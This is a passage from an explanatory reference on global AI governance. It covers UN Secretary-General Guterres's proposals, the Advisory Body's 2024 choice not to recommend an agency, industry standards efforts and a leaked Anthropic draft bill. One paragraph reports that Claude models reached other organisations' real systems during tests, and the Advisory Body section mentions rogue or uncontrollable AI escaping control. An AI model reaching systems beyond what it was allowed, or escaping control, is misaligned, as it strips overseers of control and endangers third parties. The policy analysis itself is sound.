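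Defenders of open models also argue that once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and no inspector can recall them. An agency that wanted control would therefore have to restrict publication, which would hurt universities, small companies and countries without a frontier lab. They also say open models allow a kind of verification without an agency, because any competent researcher can examine them.

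This argument works better for cybersecurity than for biology. In cybersecurity, defenders can use an open model to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Amodei points out in his June essay that severe biological risks may be harder to manage because attackers have a strong advantage. Even if everyone had the same model, they would still need a vaccine. Users can also remove an open model's protections, and no one can undo the release if a researcher later finds a danger.

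Other critics doubt the large companies' motives. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the coalition behind Prohibition, which included Baptists who sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers who profited from the ban. He likened some AI executives to the bootleggers, saying they wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025.

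The charge is plausible because audits and licences cost a large company relatively little and can ruin a small one. Companies that help to write the standards can also choose ones they already meet. The tighter chip controls that Amodei supports would also hurt Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Quartz read his January essay partly as a "positioning statement" for his company.

Amodei responded to Sacks in a statement that Anthropic published that month, promising to "stand up for the policies we believe are right". He also pointed out that SB 53, the California law Anthropic supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. His June 2026 proposal would likewise apply only to models above a threshold of computing power.

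A company can profit from a rule that the public also needs, so motives alone can't settle whether an agency is a good idea. But they do suggest that licences and standards that incumbents help to write deserve the most suspicion, because these could easily keep competitors out. Inspections that begin with the largest companies are a less attractive way for incumbents to do that, since they would be inspected first.

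### The industry's own standards body

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that on 15 September OpenAI confirmed the work. The planned body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

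FINRA is a private organisation, but it depends heavily on the state. It writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel them from the industry. Brokers that deal with the public generally have to join. A government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the AI companies initially wanted federal oversight for their body as well. They now plan to proceed without it and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Without a law behind it, the body could not force Meta or xAI to join, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave.

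The three companies have also disagreed about whether the body should test models itself. If it did, it could apply the same tests to every member and build its own expertise, but its staff would be judging the companies that founded it. Alternatively, it could set standards for independent evaluators and let them do the testing. This would put more distance between the testers and the companies, although evaluators who depend on AI companies for fees or access may hesitate to fail them. Under either arrangement, government funding or a rule that someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator would reduce the conflict of interest.

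An industry body could set standards, collect incident reports and perhaps verify that its members keep their promises. It could not replace an international agency, because it would have no authority over states or companies that don't join. But if the agency worked like ICAO and audited each country's system of supervision, an American industry body could supply it with tests and trained evaluators. The risk is that governments treat a voluntary body as sufficient and never create the public one.

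### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

The leaked draft fell short of Amodei's June essay in two ways. In the essay, he wanted either a government agency to evaluate models, or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. Under the draft, evaluators would need no licence. He also wanted the government to block any model that did not meet high safety standards, as it can block an aeroplane whose manufacturer has not shown that it is safe. Under the draft, the government could block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

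The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic had helped to pass safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic replied that the wording of the clause on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite the clause. Rewriting it would not change the rules on evaluators or the test for blocking a model.

The court requirement has a reasonable defence. In his June essay, Amodei called for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and a judge could stop an administration from blocking a model to punish its developer. But a court could provide that protection without such a high standard of proof. Companies may also circulate a modest bill because they think it can pass, and a leaked draft is not a final position. In November, Amodei (2026) published principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*,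 along with voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

Anthropic has been more forthcoming about its conduct than the leaked draft bill would suggest. Stanciuc notes that the company disclosed four cases in the summer of 2026 in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during tests. It has also invited evaluators inside before any law required it. The draft matters for the international debate because an agency would probably rely on national governments to act on its findings. If inspectors found a dangerous model at an American company, the US government would need the legal power to stop its release, and under the draft it would first have to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

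## The UN Secretary-General from 2023 to 2026

As UN Secretary-General, António Guterres could propose an international AI agency, appoint experts to study the idea and call meetings about it, but he could not create one. In 2023 he spoke in favour of an agency inspired by the IAEA. Over the next two years he promoted a scientific panel and a global dialogue instead. In November 2026, five weeks before he was due to leave office, he asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks.

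### Support for a new body in 2023

Guterres first backed the idea in June 2023, about three weeks after OpenAI's founders published their proposal. He said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one.

The UN Charter makes the Secretary-General the organisation's chief administrator and lets him bring threats to peace to the Security Council's attention, but it does not let him write treaties or order inspections. The General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, can set up panels and forums but cannot oblige a state to admit inspectors. That would take a treaty or a binding decision by the Security Council.

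On 18 July 2023 Guterres told the UN Security Council that he backed calls by some states for a new UN body "to support collective efforts to govern this extraordinary technology", according to The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023). He named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models.

A body modelled on the IPCC would only assess evidence, so Guterres had endorsed a new institution without committing to inspections. A government that wanted only a panel of scientists could still agree with him.

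In October 2023 Guterres convened the Advisory Body to study the options, which he could do without a vote. This was a sensible step because he had named three models but had no power to create any of them. The experts could compare the models while governments were still deciding what they wanted, and their recommendations would carry some weight in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. But they were also free to recommend something weaker than an agency.

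A week after the Advisory Body's launch, Guterres spoke at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. UN News' *At UK’s AI Summit, Guterres says risks outweigh rewards without global oversight* (2023) reported that he wanted global oversight of AI to rest on the principles of the UN Charter. He also called for a "sustained and structured conversation" about AI's risks and opportunities, and offered the UN as the place to hold it.

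### The move towards a panel and a dialogue

The Advisory Body's final report, in September 2024, stopped short of recommending an agency, mainly because its members did not think the evidence yet justified one. Guterres praised the report. In remarks published by the United Nations, he listed the new institutions and programmes it proposed:

- a scientific panel on AI
- a global dialogue on AI governance
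- a fund to help poorer countries benefit from AI
- a network to build up AI skills, particularly in developing countries
- an exchange for technical standards
- a global framework for data
- a small AI office within the UN

The panel would provide scientific assessment, and the exchange would help set standards. Nothing on the list would verify that states or companies were keeping their commitments, or penalise those that weren't.

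In December 2024, Guterres urged the Security Council to support the first two proposals, the panel and the dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The General Assembly established both in August 2025. Guterres's spokesman called the decision "a significant step forward" in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*.

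At the launch of the Global Dialogue that September, Guterres described a system with three pillars (policy, science and capacity), none of which involved inspection. In *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, he called the Dialogue, which was the policy pillar, the world's principal venue for discussing AI together.

He still used the nuclear comparison, but for a different purpose. Speaking to the Security Council the day before the launch, he cited nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases in which countries had dealt with a dangerous technology by agreeing on rules and building institutions, but he did not ask for an equivalent institution for AI. According to Mishra's *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council*, the only legally binding agreement he requested was a ban on lethal autonomous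 weapons that operate without human control.

Guterres is not known to have withdrawn his support for an agency. The simplest explanation for the change is that he promoted what member states were willing to create. If he had kept asking for inspectors, he might have lost the panel as well. Alternatively, the Advisory Body may have persuaded him that an agency was premature. His public statements fit either explanation.

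### Stronger warnings in 2026

Guterres became more critical of AI developers in 2026. At a press conference on 1 July with the Scientific Panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, he described the Panel as the first global and fully independent scientific body set up to assess AI's effects on economies and societies (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Panel had already warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

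The Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after its launch event the previous September. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*, Guterres said that AI companies were in effect running an experiment on society "without a plan and without consent". He mostly proposed common standards, arguing that "safety travels with the technology" if countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility.

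On 16 September Guterres came closer to asking for verification. Several AI executives had just called for a slowdown, and OpenAI had paused some of its work. He warned that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Slowing AI down when it became too dangerous would take "more than good intentions", he said, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

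The Secretary-General's objection to voluntary pauses is a good argument for outside checks, though he did not say who should carry them out. He also wanted governments to work out when increasingly powerful systems would need stronger protections, which would amount to setting capability thresholds.

Guterres gave his final address to the General Assembly six days later. He urged leaders to regulate AI and overhaul UN institutions that were struggling to cope with global problems (Slodkowski, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI curbs and end to wars*). He also called for work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework backed by independent oversight (Global Times, 2026, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*). Trump rejected global control of AI in the same debate.

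### The Bridgetown appeal

Guterres repeated the proposal on 23 November 2026 at a special summit on AI safety that the UN and the Barbadian government had organised in Bridgetown. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him calling on member states to "begin discussions" on the framework. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he wanted them to develop it within a year and put independent, credible oversight in place.

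Discussions are much easier to start than to finish in a year. Almost three years passed between President Eisenhower's proposal for the IAEA in December 1953 and agreement on its statute in October 1956, even though the United States was leading the effort. A year may be enough for a voluntary framework, but it is probably too short for a treaty with inspections, especially over American objections.

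Guterres's appeal covers three of the five functions clearly:

- **Scientific assessment.** He said that countries needed a shared understanding of emerging risks.
- **Standard-setting.** He asked for shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards and basic transparency requirements.
- **Incident reporting.** He wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another. He did not specify who would receive the reports or whether companies would have to file them.

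The appeal covers verification only in part and does not cover enforcement. Guterres called for "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", which means someone other than the developer would examine a model, but that could be a UN inspector, a national safety institute or a private firm that the developer pays. He did not say whether the evaluators would have a legal right to enter a company or see its records, or whether anyone would check that governments were keeping their promises.

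He also asked for support so that every country could carry out the measures, but this support is not one of the five functions.

The proposal is for a framework, a set of agreed rules and practices that countries can adopt without creating an organisation to police them, so it does not amount to an IAEA-style agency. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that the starting point could be an agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. The appeal does not rule out governments later giving that oversight to an international agency. Guterres had backed a new body in July 2023 without specifying its powers, whereas in Bridgetown he was more specific about what oversight should involve but did not propose a body to carry it out.

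Guterres argued that the UN should have a leading role because power is moving from governments to a small number of companies and individuals. He admitted that institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for this, but he thought only the UN had the legitimacy to lead, because the whole world is represented there. He noted that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

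Wide membership would make common standards fairer and might lead more countries to use them. It would help less with verification, which depends on access to a few companies in a few countries. Guterres said the ability to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Inspectors would need the consent of those two governments far more than the support of the other 111.

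### The Security Council's meetings on AI

The Security Council could give an AI body powers that a Secretary-General can't. In 1991 it created a special commission to inspect Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and Iraq was legally bound to cooperate. The Council held formal meetings on AI every year from 2023 to 2026 but did not create an AI body at any of them.

| Date | Convened by | Speakers from outside government included |
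|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi of the China-UK Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford University |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |

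Each government that convened a meeting held the Council's presidency, which passes to a different member every month. The president can choose the subject of a special debate, so a meeting on AI shows that one government wanted to discuss it, not that the Council was close to a decision.

The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the July 2023 meeting, and South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, chaired the one in September 2025. Guterres spoke at both and in December 2024. France organised the September 2026 meeting, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to Brief UNSC Amid Growing Calls for AI Safeguards* (2026).

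Some of the outside speakers made proposals other than regulation. According to Digital Watch, Li proposed a multilateral research institute, which would be closer to CERN than to the IAEA. Choi wanted governments to invest in smaller, more adaptable AI systems so that more people could build them.

The Security Council's meeting on AI in September 2026 was its fourth, although some press reports miscount them, and its first devoted to the safety risks of frontier systems. To create an inspectorate, the Council would need nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from a permanent member. At least one veto seems likely, because Russia questioned in 2023 whether the Council should discuss AI at all, and the United States has since rejected global governance of AI.

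### The candidates to succeed Guterres

Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga nominated for Secretary-General, compared regulating AI to regulating nuclear weapons when she spoke to the news agency AFP on 16 September 2026. Digital Journal ran the story under the headline *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

A-Baki's words were less specific than the headline. She said that humanity's most important tasks were to give up nuclear weapons and ensure that AI was regulated, according to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026). She thought the United States and China had to reach an agreement on AI, and that Presidents Trump and Xi should cooperate instead of competing. She did not describe an agency, inspections or a treaty. Regulating AI like nuclear weapons could mean checking what states do, restricting who may have the technology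 or abolishing it, and her remarks don't show which she meant.

A-Baki, a former Ecuadorian ambassador to Washington, also described herself as a very good friend of Trump. Good relations with him could help a Secretary-General raise the subject, but Trump objects to global control of AI, whoever proposes it.

Her rivals included Michelle Bachelet, María Fernanda Espinosa, Rafael Grossi, Rebeca Grynspan, Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett and Macky Sall, all of whom took part in a UN town hall in July, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?*. Their views on an AI agency are less clear. Grossi has led the IAEA for six years, according to Arab News' *Who are the candidates running for UN secretary-general?* (2026). He knows better than most people what international inspectors can achieve, but one cannot tell from his job whether he would want them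 for AI.

Candidates also have a reason to be cautious. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, and any permanent member can veto a candidate. Someone who campaigned for a global AI inspectorate would risk losing American support. A candidate's silence on the idea during the campaign is therefore weak evidence of what they would do in office.

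Rodrigues Birkett, from Guyana, was narrowly ahead in the Council's second informal poll in August. By 4 December the Council had not agreed on anyone and eight candidates remained, according to Arab News' *UN still hasn’t agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The UN Charter does not specify what happens if the Council fails to agree (Massoud, *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres’s successor?*, 2026). Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so most of the year he gave governments to agree on the framework will fall under his successor, who will have no more power than he had to make them negotiate.

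## Why the UN Advisory Body did not recommend an agency in 2024

In September 2024, the Advisory Body decided against proposing an international AI agency, although Guterres had publicly said he would welcome one. Its members thought nobody had yet made the case for an agency with strong powers, and that governments did not want to pay for one. They also described what might change their minds and what an agency could then do.

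### The mandate and the members

The Advisory Body's terms of reference called for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, would analyse options for governing AI internationally. The second, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations on the functions, form, and timelines" for a new agency. The word "may" left members free not to recommend one. The terms also required them to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect the prerogatives of states and industry, and both requirements favoured a modest proposal.

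The UN chose the Advisory Body's 39 members from more than 2,000 nominations (UN, 2024). The members came from 33 countries and included officials, academics, campaigners and company executives. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired it.

The 39 members of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI served in a personal capacity, so its report doesn't commit their governments or employers. The body called the report a "majority consensus" and did not expect any member to endorse every point. The report therefore doesn't show how many members would have preferred an agency.

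### Functions before institutions

The Advisory Body published its first report, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), less than two months after its launch. It had reviewed institutions including the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC, and concluded that none could serve as an exact template for AI. The body focused on what an international system would have to do and left open whether one institution or a network should do it, an approach it called "form follows function".

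The members listed seven broad functions, divided them into 15 tasks and roughly estimated how long each would take to set up. This approach was sensible, because people can argue for years about whether AI needs an IAEA or an IPCC without saying what the new body's staff would do. The members allowed 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, 12 to 24 months for standard-setting, and 36 months for monitoring, verification and enforcement. Counted from the interim report, the 36 months would have ended in December 2026.

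The members used "enforcement" to mean fairly mild measures, such as ways to share information, settle disputes and assign liability, and did not mention sanctions. But they thought existing institutions would not be enough, and that new coordinating and supervisory functions should go to "a new organizational structure". They also could not rule out a need for legally binding global rules.

### What the final report recommended

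The final report came out on 19 September 2024. Its seven recommendations included a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a small AI office within the UN Secretariat.

In paragraph 194, the Advisory Body's members wrote that they did "not currently recommend" an agency. Their main reason, given in paragraph 181 as they introduced the AI office, was that the argument for a body able to monitor AI, verify compliance and enforce rules "has not been made thus far". They added that member states had shown little appetite for "an expensive new organization". They therefore concentrated on what the UN could realistically achieve within a year.

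The next few pages explain why the members did not think any existing institution could simply be copied:

- **The IAEA.** Nuclear energy depends on specific materials and well-defined processes, and states control much of what is needed. AI is a much vaguer category, and companies as well as states hold its most powerful capabilities. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the members expected AI weapons to be neither.
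- **CERN.** The members considered it a better model for sharing AI's benefits, because it pools money, talent and infrastructure. But they thought AI needed a more distributed approach than experimental physics.
- **ICAO and the International Maritime Organization.** These bodies deal with mature technologies whose civilian uses are easy to separate from military ones, and they can rely on established national regulators. General-purpose AI has no such clear division.

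The members also pointed to bodies that promote compliance without a treaty, such as the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Task Force countries review one another's rules, and a country that ignores the recommendations damages its reputation. This suggests that governments could begin to check each other's AI commitments before agreeing on an inspectorate.

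### Conditions for thinking again

In paragraph 206 the members warned that AI's speed, autonomy and opacity might make any response too late if the world waited for a threat to emerge. They suggested three possible thresholds for starting work on a stronger institution:

- "the prospect of uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems being developed"
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
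- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of "superintelligence", which the members did not think any system had in 2024

Until then, they proposed a "watching brief", in which a diverse group of experts would watch for these dangers. The scientific panel could commission research on the question for its quarterly digests, and governments could use the policy dialogue to share information about serious incidents. Member states would decide whether to begin a formal process.

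The members also listed six functions that an agency might have. The table compares these functions with the five in this reference and with what the seven recommendations offered in the meantime.

| Possible function of an agency | Nearest of the five functions | What the members recommended in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop standards and norms for AI safety | Standard-setting | An exchange to compare standards and find gaps |
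| Monitor AI systems that could threaten peace or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law | Scientific assessment | Regular reports by a scientific panel |
| Receive and investigate reports of incidents and misuse | Incident reporting | Voluntary sharing of incidents between governments |
| Verify compliance with international obligations | Verification | Nothing |
| Coordinate accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm | Enforcement, in part | Nothing |
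| Promote cooperation on peaceful uses of AI | None | A fund, a training network and a data framework |

Even this future agency would have had no explicit power to punish anyone. The members mentioned enforcement powers when they discussed a stronger institution in general terms, but in their list of functions, the agency's only role in accountability is to coordinate it.

### Testing the argument

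The argument against recommending an agency in 2024 runs roughly as follows:

1. The world should create a powerful agency only if AI's risks justify it.
2. By 2024, nobody had shown that they did.
3. Member states did not want an expensive new organisation.
4. No existing institution was a close enough model.
5. Lighter institutions could start quickly and would give enough warning to build something stronger later.

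Requiring a justification for an agency is reasonable, but the decision can depend on who has to provide it. In the interim report, the members cited the precautionary principle and wrote that scientific uncertainty about risks "should not lead to governance paralysis". By that standard, a plausible danger could be enough to justify preparing an agency. But in the final report they seem to expect the agency's supporters to prove their case first.

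In 2024 it was reasonable to say that nobody had proved the case for an agency. Much of the evidence for catastrophic risk was still theoretical, and even OpenAI's founders had wanted their proposed authority to oversee only future systems. But the Advisory Body's members said only that this "became clear" in consultations, and did not set out the arguments they had heard for an agency. In May 2024 they commissioned a survey of 348 experts from 68 countries on AI risks, including how worried they were about 14 kinds of harm, but the answers can't show whether inspections would help. The members had a mandate to study an agency, so they were unusually well placed to make the case themselves or explain why it failed.

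There is better evidence that governments lacked enthusiasm. In its response to the interim report, the Biden administration called any proposals for new UN processes, panels, funds or partnerships "premature" and preferred to strengthen existing institutions. It doubted that a scientific panel could reach a consensus, because AI researchers disagreed about what counted as good evidence. Since it objected to a scientific panel, it was unlikely to support an agency with inspectors.

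However, the members recommended the panel, along with a fund and an office that Washington had not wanted either, so they were clearly willing to go further than governments on some things. The final report doesn't say which states opposed an agency, or how many. Artigas said at a briefing in August 2024 that the members had consulted independent experts for the report and had shared information with member states, according to the UN's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). The report itself mentions briefings and regular consultations with member states. Its claim about the states' appetite is plausible, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

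The lack of a perfect model is also a weak reason not to recommend an agency. It is a reason not to copy the IAEA, but governments could still design something new, and the Advisory Body's members said that any future agency would need a "tailored approach".

The contrast with nuclear technology is also weaker for frontier AI than for AI in general. A criminal can misuse an existing model cheaply and in secret, but training a frontier model takes a lot of computing power. The members called computing power one of the biggest barriers to entry. They noted that developing countries hosted none of the 100 leading computing clusters, which they used as a rough guide to who could train large models. Frontier development was therefore expensive and unevenly distributed, much like the nuclear materials in their comparison.

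The most doubtful assumption is that the warning would come in time. The members cited the path from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as an example of how controls can grow stronger. But that took 94 years, and armies used poison gas on a huge scale in the meantime. Even if a scientific panel spotted a danger early, governments would still have to negotiate an agency, fund it and hire people who understood the technology.

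The thresholds don't solve this problem. One is the deployment of an untraceable system, which nobody will know about until the system is already in use. Another is the "prospect" of uncontrollable AI, which arguably existed before the members wrote the threshold down. In the interim report, they had said that nobody could rule out a rogue AI escaping human control. They did not specify how likely such an event had to be, or who would decide that a threshold had been crossed. A later section discusses whether AI has since crossed one.

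### Too ambitious or too timid?

Some critics thought the Advisory Body wanted too much. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN’s blueprint* (Kerry, 2024), published in August 2024, Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, responded to a leaked draft from July. The draft had already declined to recommend an agency, but Kerry still objected that it would place the UN above work that smaller groups were doing faster, such as the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI and the safety institutes that several countries had set up. He thought AI was "far from ripe for centralized governance", and that a body of 193 countries with very different interests would be slow and might deepen their divisions. He wanted the UN to concentrate on giving poorer countries access to AI.

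The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had likewise predicted that several overlapping institutions would govern AI, rather than a single agency. The Advisory Body's "networked" approach was close to this view, though it gave the UN a larger role than Kerry wanted.

The members replied that the smaller groups left out most of the world. They examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. Kerry answered that this count overlooked other ways of participating, and he listed countries such as Brazil, Kenya and India that had joined at least one international effort. He is right about discussion and standards, which a small group can often handle well, but a voluntary code doesn't settle who will check that its signatories follow it.

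Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake, the body's rapporteurs, wrote in the Taipei Times (2024) that the UN was the only truly global body with the legitimacy to bring governments together. They argued that the first step was to agree on the nature and scale of AI's opportunities and challenges, "not to compel governance". This position answers the charge that the UN was trying to run everything, but it exposes the report to more criticism from those who thought it did too little.

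GPD's *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024) made that complaint within days of publication. GPD, a digital rights organisation, thought the members had abandoned "form follows function" and had merely filled gaps in the existing patchwork. It compared the result to a "plug-in". GPD wanted the UN to do more to align national rules with human rights, but it was not asking for nuclear-style inspectors, and it worried that a central AI office would give outside groups less influence.

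Other experts thought the UN was paying too little attention to the most dangerous systems. In 2024 a council of former presidents of the General Assembly called for a panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), arguing that earlier work, including the Advisory Body's, had focused more on narrower AI. The nine panellists included Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn, a former member of the Advisory Body. According to *Governance of the transition to AGI*, a post on the blog dw2 (2025), the panel warned in its report that AGI could arrive before the end of the decade and that setting up international governance would take years. The panel asked for an urgent study of whether an agency was feasible, rather than recommending that one be created immediately, and noted that AGI would be far more complicated to govern than nuclear energy.

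The Advisory Body could fairly reply that it chose to focus on near-term risks and opportunities for which it had scientific evidence. But a feasibility study would have cost little, required no one to accept inspections, and shortened the delay if a threshold were crossed.

### What the members said afterwards

Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy and a member of the body, presented the decision as temporary. At the launch he said an agency wasn't needed for now, "but it's not saying that we would never need something like that", according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. Ermert reports in *UN enters the game as a global AI governance platform* that he said the idea could be reconsidered if AI's risks made such an institution's functions necessary. Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez, an international lawyer on the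 body, told Silicon Republic in *UN AI body* that plans for an agency with enforcement functions "should continue to be discussed".

Artigas sounded more sceptical two months later. In *This United Nations AI official explains why she doesn’t want an international agency for AI*, Burleigh (2024) reports her argument that existing treaties and organisations already covered many of the issues. For instance, the Geneva Convention applied to AI in defence, and the World Intellectual Property Organization dealt with intellectual property. She also argued that a new agency would require a huge reorganisation.

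More evidence of danger could answer the report's objection that nobody has made the case for an agency, but not these objections, because it would not make a reorganisation any easier. Artigas's examples are also not the hardest ones, since neither the laws of war nor intellectual property law makes anyone responsible for checking whether a company can control the model it is training.

By July 2026 at least one member of the body, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, wanted to go further. She and Simon Chesterman, who had also been involved in the body's work, called for a blueprint for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026). They argued that the risks were "no longer speculative", citing AI agents, new cyber capabilities and recently discovered security weaknesses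 around the world. They also complained that many leading companies asked for trust while resisting outside scrutiny.

The proposed agency would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for testing and monitoring, and give governments a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model, and the proposal does not explicitly give it the power to inspect or punish developers. The agency would therefore be a stronger institution than the Advisory Body recommended, but not clearly an IAEA-style one.

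### A refusal or a postponement?

The wording of the final report suggests that the members were postponing the question of an agency. They wrote "thus far", "not yet" and "currently", and they described both the circumstances that might justify an agency and the work it could do. They said in the executive summary that their calculations "may change" if the risks became more acute, and in the main text that the calculations "will change".

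However, the final report postponed the decision on an agency without setting a date to reconsider it or requiring anyone to do so. The interim report had at least estimated how long verification would take to set up. A government that opposes an agency can accept all three thresholds and argue indefinitely that AI has not reached them.

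## What UN member states created instead of an agency

Instead of an agency, UN member states created a panel of scientists and an annual meeting. They promised both in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, agreed on the details in August 2025 and appointed the scientists in February 2026. Neither can inspect AI developers, and governments do not seem to have considered giving either one that power.

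### What governments promised in 2024

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body published its final report. The Compact is a political commitment, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind governments.

ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces the Compact's commitments on AI. Governments promised to help developing countries build, use and govern AI systems, and to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight. They also agreed to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which the Advisory Body had recommended.

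The Compact left the most contentious details for later, such as who would choose the scientists and whether the Dialogue could negotiate agreements.

### How the drafts changed in 2025

Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations, which began in January 2025. They issued a first draft and four revisions, according to the UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The table shows how two of the most disputed provisions changed.

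| Draft | Who would choose the Panel's experts | What the Dialogue would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 lead experts, and the General Assembly would elect 40 advisers | A summary by the co-chairs |
| 15 May | A committee of 20, half elected by governments and half appointed by the Secretary-General | A declaration adopted by the General Assembly |
| 4 June | The Secretary-General would propose 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
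| 24 June | As on 4 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| 17 July | As on 4 June | A declaration negotiated by governments |
| 26 August (adopted) | As on 4 June | Consultations to agree on "common understandings" |

The adopted resolution dropped the Panel's proposed explicit role in warning governments. In February, the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) summarised the first consultations. The tasks it listed for the Panel included scanning for new developments, giving early warnings about fast-moving technologies and starting research on countries' capacity gaps. The resolution includes none of these and limits the Panel to synthesising and analysing existing research.

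A business group, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), had asked for a similar limit. It wanted the March draft to state clearly that the Panel would not conduct new research. The May draft referred to "existing research", but governments may have wanted that wording anyway.

Governments also gave up a standing body of their own, a "Plenary on AI" that was in the May draft but gone by June. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a summary by a civil society project, describes it as a forum where governments would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give the Panel input. An agency would need a similar forum for governments to supervise it, so the Plenary might have been something to build on.

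The Plenary's disappearance suited richer countries. Tony Oweke negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations. He writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and have more say in nominating experts. He says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Both sides had a reasonable concern. Governments might ignore a panel in which they had no say, but if they had influence over it, they could suppress findings that embarrassed them.

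Few people outside the richer countries liked the June draft. Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called it a "clear regression" because it gave governments more control over appointments and left civil society less room to take part. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, would not support it either and wanted more help for poorer countries in shaping their own AI policies.

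Like the UN's 4 June draft, the adopted resolution also excludes military AI from the scope of both bodies and requires the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources. The military exclusion would be a serious problem for turning either body into an IAEA-style agency, because the IAEA checks that civilian nuclear technology is not diverted to military use.
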